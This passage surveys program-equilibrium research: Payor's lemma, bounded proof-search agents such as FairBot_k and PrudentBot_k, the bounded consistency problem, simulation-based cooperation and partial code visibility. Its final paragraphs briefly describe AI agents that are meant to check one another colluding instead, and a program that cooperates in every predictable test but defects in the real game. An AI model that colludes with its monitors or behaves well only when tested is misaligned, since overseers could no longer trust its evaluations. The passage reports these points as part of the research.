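In February 2023 Critch posted *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which reaches cooperation by a different result, due to James Payor. *Payor's lemma*, stated without limits on proof length, is:

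> If S proves □(□x → x) → x, then S proves x.

Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) reads □x → x as "the group is trustworthy", in the narrow sense that if the group has verified that it will cooperate, it will. The assumption is then that the group cooperates if it has verified that it is trustworthy. The proof takes five lines:

1. x → (□x → x), because a conditional is true whenever its second half is.
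2. □x → □(□x → x), by applying the provability rules to line 1.
3. □x → x, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□x → x), because S has just proved line 3.
5. x, from line 4 and the assumption.

As *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023) points out, the proof uses only necessitation and distribution. It no longer needs the auxiliary sentence ψ or inner necessitation, the rule whose bounded form took up most of the Lean project. Critch counts about 6 lines of logic, compared with about 18 for a proof of cooperation that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

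Payor's lemma requires different agents from FairBot because its assumption is stronger than that of Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that everyone in the group cooperates, and let □x mean that every member's proof system proves x. FairBot's code guarantees □x → x, which is enough for Löb's theorem but not for Payor's lemma. Each member must now cooperate if it can prove □x → x, that is, if it can prove that a proof of general cooperation would be enough to bring it about. If all members follow this rule, the lemma's assumption holds and everyone cooperates.

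A reader of Critch's post suggested a test for two programs that is closer to CIMCIC's. Program A cooperates if and only if it can prove "if A *provably* cooperates, then B cooperates". Without limits on proof length, this program is unexploitable. If A finds such a proof, S can verify this and so prove that A provably cooperates. From this and the conditional, S can prove that B cooperates, which must be true if S is sound.

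Length limits make the new tests riskier. Critch has only sketched a bounded lemma, in the comments under his post, though adding lengths to the five lines looks easy. The agents might search up to 2k characters for a proof of □_k x → x. But this conditional is also true if x has no proof within k characters. Against DefectBot, x is false, so it has no such proof, and a long enough search would find a proof that none exists. The agent would then cooperate with DefectBot. This cannot happen without length limits, because a consistent S never proves that a statement has no proof at all. A bounded version would need an outer limit long enough for the five lines but too short for a proof that the inner search fails.

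The main reason to keep working on Payor's lemma may be that it looks easier than Löb's theorem to adapt to probabilistic beliefs. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) notes that cooperation through Löb's theorem is fragile, since it can depend on exactly how strong each side's proof system is, and that the theorem does not carry over to probabilities. An agent can be confident that its belief about x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely. The post does not get as far as a decision procedure for agents with probabilistic beliefs. In a note added to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb*, Payor concedes that his constructions may be closer to simply using Löb's theorem than he first thought.

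## What the theorem does not settle: failed searches, search time and partly visible code

The bounded Löb theorem can show that a proof exists and is short enough for a program to find. But FairBot_k defects when it finds no proof, and the theorem gives no way to show that a search will fail, or that S has a short proof of the failure. This matters whenever one program's move depends on another program's search failing.

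### FairBot_k against CUPOD_k

FairBot_k looks for a proof that CUPOD_k cooperates, while CUPOD_k looks for a proof that FairBot_k defects. If both searches fail, both programs return their default moves. The outcome is (D,C), with 3 points for FairBot_k and 0 for CUPOD_k. Critch and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that this happens for large k, but could not prove it.

The bounded Löb theorem does not help here. Suppose FairBot_k found a proof that CUPOD_k cooperates. FairBot_k would then cooperate, so a sound S could not prove that FairBot_k defects, and CUPOD_k would cooperate. This resembles the other self-fulfilling proofs, but the argument assumes that S is sound, which S cannot prove about itself, so the theorem's hypothesis is not available.

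A symmetry argument suggests, but does not prove, that the outcome is (D,C). Exchanging C and D in FairBot_k's code gives CUPOD_k, so one would expect both searches to succeed or both to fail. They can't both succeed, because FairBot_k would then cooperate with a program that defects. If the expectation is right, both searches fail, so FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates.

Critch and colleagues pointed out that this argument is flawed because the exchange changes the programs but not the proof system. If S represents C as 0 and D as 1, a proof that some program returns 0 might be a few characters shorter than the matching proof for 1. For some values of k, one search could then succeed while the other failed, and the outcome would be (C,C) or (D,D).

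Duclaux and colleagues designed their proof system to remove this asymmetry. The axiom about its two move symbols makes one of them 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the two symbols throughout any proof gives a valid proof of the exchanged statement, with exactly the same length. This works because the axioms of Peano Arithmetic do not contain the symbols and the rules of logic treat all constants alike. It also works for the extra axiom, because the exchange only reverses the order of its two halves, and the system includes the reversed version as an axiom too.

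S normally refers to a program by its code number, and exchanging the symbols for C and D does not change that number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore name each program by an expression that reconstructs it from the two symbols, so that exchanging them turns the name of FairBot_k into the name of CUPOD_k.

With these names, the two searches must succeed or fail together, and the symmetry argument works. FairBot_k defects and CUPOD_k cooperates for every k, not just large k. The proof does not cover systems that treat C and D differently.

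### When a program needs a proof of failure

In that match, neither program had to prove that the other's search fails. Such a proof can be too long to find. Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program called AntiBot, which searches for a proof of at most k characters that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Any such proof would make AntiBot cooperate, so the proof's conclusion would be false. If S is sound, no such proof exists, and AntiBot defects. S can still prove that AntiBot defects with a longer proof that checks every string of up to k characters.

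The same difficulty leaves some matches undecided. CupodTrollBot_k defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent is literally CUPOD_k, and cooperates otherwise. It always cooperates with FairBot_k, because FairBot_k is a different program and a sound S cannot prove otherwise. But FairBot_k cooperates in return only if it finds a proof, also of at most k characters, that CupodTrollBot_k's search fails.

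S can easily prove that the two programs have different texts, but it is harder for S to prove that it has no proof that the texts are the same. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that FairBot_k is CUPOD_k. With a few more lines, a proof that the search fails would therefore also show that S has no proof of a contradiction within about k characters.

The *bounded consistency problem* is whether S can prove, in about n characters, that it has no proof of a contradiction of at most n characters. If FairBot_k finds the proof it needs against CupodTrollBot_k, the answer is yes and the outcome is (C,C). If it does not, FairBot_k defects and the outcome is (D,C).

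For each fixed n, S can prove its consistency up to n characters by checking every string, so the only question is how long the shortest proof is. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews what logicians know about this length. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that it is at least n^ε for some positive number ε. The argument uses a statement much like the one about AntiBot: "this statement has no proof of at most m characters". The statement is true, and every proof of it is longer than m characters. If it had a proof of at most m characters, S could verify that proof in about E(m) characters, where E is the proof expansion function, and so refute the statement. S would then contain a contradiction only slightly longer than E(m) + m characters. A proof that S has no contradiction of that length can therefore be extended to a proof of the statement with little added length.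 Since every proof of the statement is longer than m characters, the consistency proof must itself take nearly m characters. With the degree-16 polynomial from the Lean formalization as E, the lower bound is roughly n^(1/16), which is far below n.

Pudlák also proved upper bounds. For Peano Arithmetic, the length is at most polynomial in n. For some systems with finitely many axioms and a convenient rule for naming objects, it is between a constant times n/(log n)² and a constant times n. But even a linear bound would not settle the match with CupodTrollBot_k, because a proof of 2k characters satisfies such a bound and is still too long for a search that stops at k characters.

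Duclaux and colleagues described the problem as open in November 2026, and no solution seems to have appeared by early December. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) gives the same lower and upper bounds as Pudlák. Duclaux and colleagues decide 69 of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in their main table, and the other nine depend on this problem.

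It also determines whether a bounded PrudentBot is very useful. Critch and colleagues asked whether one exists, and Duclaux and colleagues later wrote one. PrudentBot_k makes the same two checks as the unbounded program, but with proofs of at most k characters, and it still defects against CooperateBot.

The difficulty comes from the second check, that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot_k passes this check only because its own search fails, so PrudentBot_k needs a proof of that failure that fits within k characters. If there is one, PrudentBot_k cooperates with FairBot_k and with its own copies. Otherwise it defects against both, and cooperates with none of the fourteen programs against which Duclaux and colleagues report its results.

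The unbounded PrudentBot avoids this problem by using a stronger proof system for the second check. A bounded version could perhaps use a longer limit for that check instead. Pudlák's upper bound suggests that a limit polynomial in k would be long enough to allow a proof that FairBot_k's search fails. Duclaux and colleagues study only a version with one shared limit. A PrudentBot with two limits would still have trouble with opponents that search longer than its second limit allows.

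### How long the search takes

Even where the theorem guarantees cooperation, FairBot_k as written could not finish a game because it would have to check too many strings. The number of strings grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of only two symbols, there are about 10^301 strings of 1,000 characters, and the proof that two copies cooperate is probably much longer than 1,000 characters.

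Critch and colleagues reply that the theorem holds whatever order the search follows. If the first string that FairBot_k tries is the proof that it cooperates with its copy, both copies halt "in a tiny fraction of a second". But the proof depends on how each program is written, so a fixed first guess is fragile in some of the same ways as comparing texts. They therefore suggest using the heuristics of proof assistants such as HOL and Coq, which look for promising steps instead of trying every string. They conjecture that a FairBot built this way could cooperate with its copy on an ordinary computer, and ask how much the two implementations could differ before this failed.

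A better search order helps only when there is a proof to find. Against DefectBot, FairBot_k must finish its search for a proof of cooperation before it can defect. A practical version could also search for a proof of defection at the same time and stop if it found one. If it found neither, it would have to give up after a fixed amount of searching, so it would defect against some opponents whose cooperation has a proof within FairBot_k's limit.

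The 2026 formalization leaves the conjecture open. Duclaux and colleagues call the searches computationally impractical and prove, without running the programs, what they would do. Their work also does not supply a string for FairBot_k to try first. Their argument relies partly on Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that certain proofs in S exist but does not provide them.

### Cooperation by simulation

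Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust program equilibrium* (2019) proposed a program that needs much less computation, called ε-grounded FairBot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the opponent's program playing against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain ends as soon as one copy cooperates without simulating. Each program back along the chain then copies that C, so both players cooperate. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note that the number of nested simulations follows a geometric distribution. If ε is 0.05, a game takes about 20 runs on average, counting the first, and fewer than 1 in 100 games need more than 100 simulations.

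However, the program is slightly exploitable. With ε = 0.05, it cooperates with DefectBot 5% of the time, so DefectBot's designer gets 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.1 points on average. That is still less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. With the payoffs used here, two copies of the program form a program equilibrium whenever ε is positive and at most 1/2.

Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof search, partly because it also works on programs that are hard to interpret. Critch and colleagues argue that a well-ordered proof search could be faster than mutual simulation. At present the case for simulation is stronger, since the simulating program is a few lines long and needs no proof search of its own. But it is only as fast as its opponent, and against FairBot_k it usually has to run FairBot_k's entire search.

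Programs may still cooperate if their designers choose different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that the unbounded FairBot cooperates with a program that simulates its opponent. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, whether it copies FairBot's move or cooperates at once. A proof that the simulating program cooperates would therefore make FairBot cooperate, and so make the simulating program cooperate. By Löb's theorem, it follows that both cooperate. CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the conditional it tries to prove, "if CIMCIC cooperates, so does its opponent", follows directly from the simulating program's code.

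PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. For the check against DefectBot, Oesterheld's version requires only a proof that the opponent defects with probability at least θ. PrudentBot and the simulating program then cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε, for example with θ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05. Oesterheld mostly ignores limits on proof length, but this pairing looks easier to handle under such limits than PrudentBot against FairBot. To prove that the simulating program usually defects against DefectBot, S only has to follow a short run in which the program copies DefectBot's D, which doesn't depend on any search failing.

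### Chance, and code that is only partly visible

The probabilistic FairBot shows that the theorem can apply to programs whose actions are somewhat unpredictable. When q = 0.9, each copy defects in at most 10% of games, so at least one defects in at most 20%, and both cooperate in at least 80%. But each program still reads all of the other's code, and only the random draw is hidden.

*Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) also assumes full access, but replaces proofs with numbers. Each player chooses a number, and its probability of cooperating rises with its own number plus γ times the other player's. Each player then repeatedly adjusts its number to raise its own payoff. Near the point where both cooperate half the time, if a player raises its number enough to become one percentage point more likely to cooperate, its opponent becomes γ percentage points more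 likely to do so. With the payoffs used here, the first change lowers the player's payoff by 0.01 points and the second raises it by 0.02 × γ, so the players move towards cooperation if γ is above 0.5.

This is weaker than what FairBot_k achieves. In the study's version of the game, the threshold is 3/7, but even with γ = 0.7 a player could still gain about one point by moving away from full cooperation. When the players started with no response to each other and had to learn how strongly to respond, they did not reliably learn to cooperate.

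Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that cannot see all of each other's code. Each program receives a probability distribution over eight possible opponents, which gives more weight to programs similar to its real opponent. A *caution* level sets how much probability must fall on opponents the program would cooperate with before it cooperates. *Transparency* is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the distribution removes, from 0 to 1. The eight programs include CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot_k, CUPOD_k and TitForTatBot, which copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. The payoffs differ slightly from those used here: mutual defection gives 0, and cooperating alone gives −1.

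They first simulated populations at full transparency, starting from 1,000 random mixtures of programs and letting programs with above-average payoffs become more common. All 1,000 populations ended in full cooperation. FairBot_k survived in every one, and in 955 of them it survived alongside CooperateBot and TitForTatBot. Mutual defection was still an equilibrium, but no population settled there.

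Two pairings in this experiment depend on the bounded consistency problem, and the researchers assumed that the necessary proofs do not fit. Under the opposite assumption, 959 populations reached full cooperation and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. The outcome also depends somewhat on the choice of programs. Adding CupodTrollBot_k and a similar program that targets FairBot_k reduced the share of fully cooperative populations to 97.5%.

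Cooperation appeared abruptly as transparency increased. At a caution level of 0.8, with similarity measured by how programs behave, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed, and every simulated population reached it. When the researchers compared the programs' code instead, the threshold was 0.57. Some abruptness is expected, because each program switches from D to C once enough probability falls on the right opponents. The single threshold depends on the assumption about the bounded consistency problem. Under the opposite assumption, cooperation at the higher caution levels also appeared in separate ranges of low transparency.

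At a caution level of 1, cooperation required full transparency. With any less transparency, a program's information can't rule out any possible opponent, including DefectBot, so a program that requires certainty never cooperates.

At any lower level of caution, FairBot_k loses the guarantee against exploitation. Suppose its information puts 85% probability on programs that would cooperate with it and 15% on DefectBot. With caution 0.8 it cooperates, and if the opponent is DefectBot, FairBot_k gets −1. The soundness of S guarantees only that the programs making up the 85% would cooperate if they were certain of facing FairBot_k, not that the real opponent is one of them. Duclaux and colleagues regard this kind of cooperation as collusion when the players are AI agents that are supposed to check one another.

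Duclaux and colleagues prove that information about the opponent's program does not change the possible outcomes of equilibria without randomization if each designer can always change a program's move without changing what the opponent sees. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is then the only such outcome. Testing a program on sample opponents has this weakness if the designer can predict the tests, because the program can cooperate in every test and defect in the real game.
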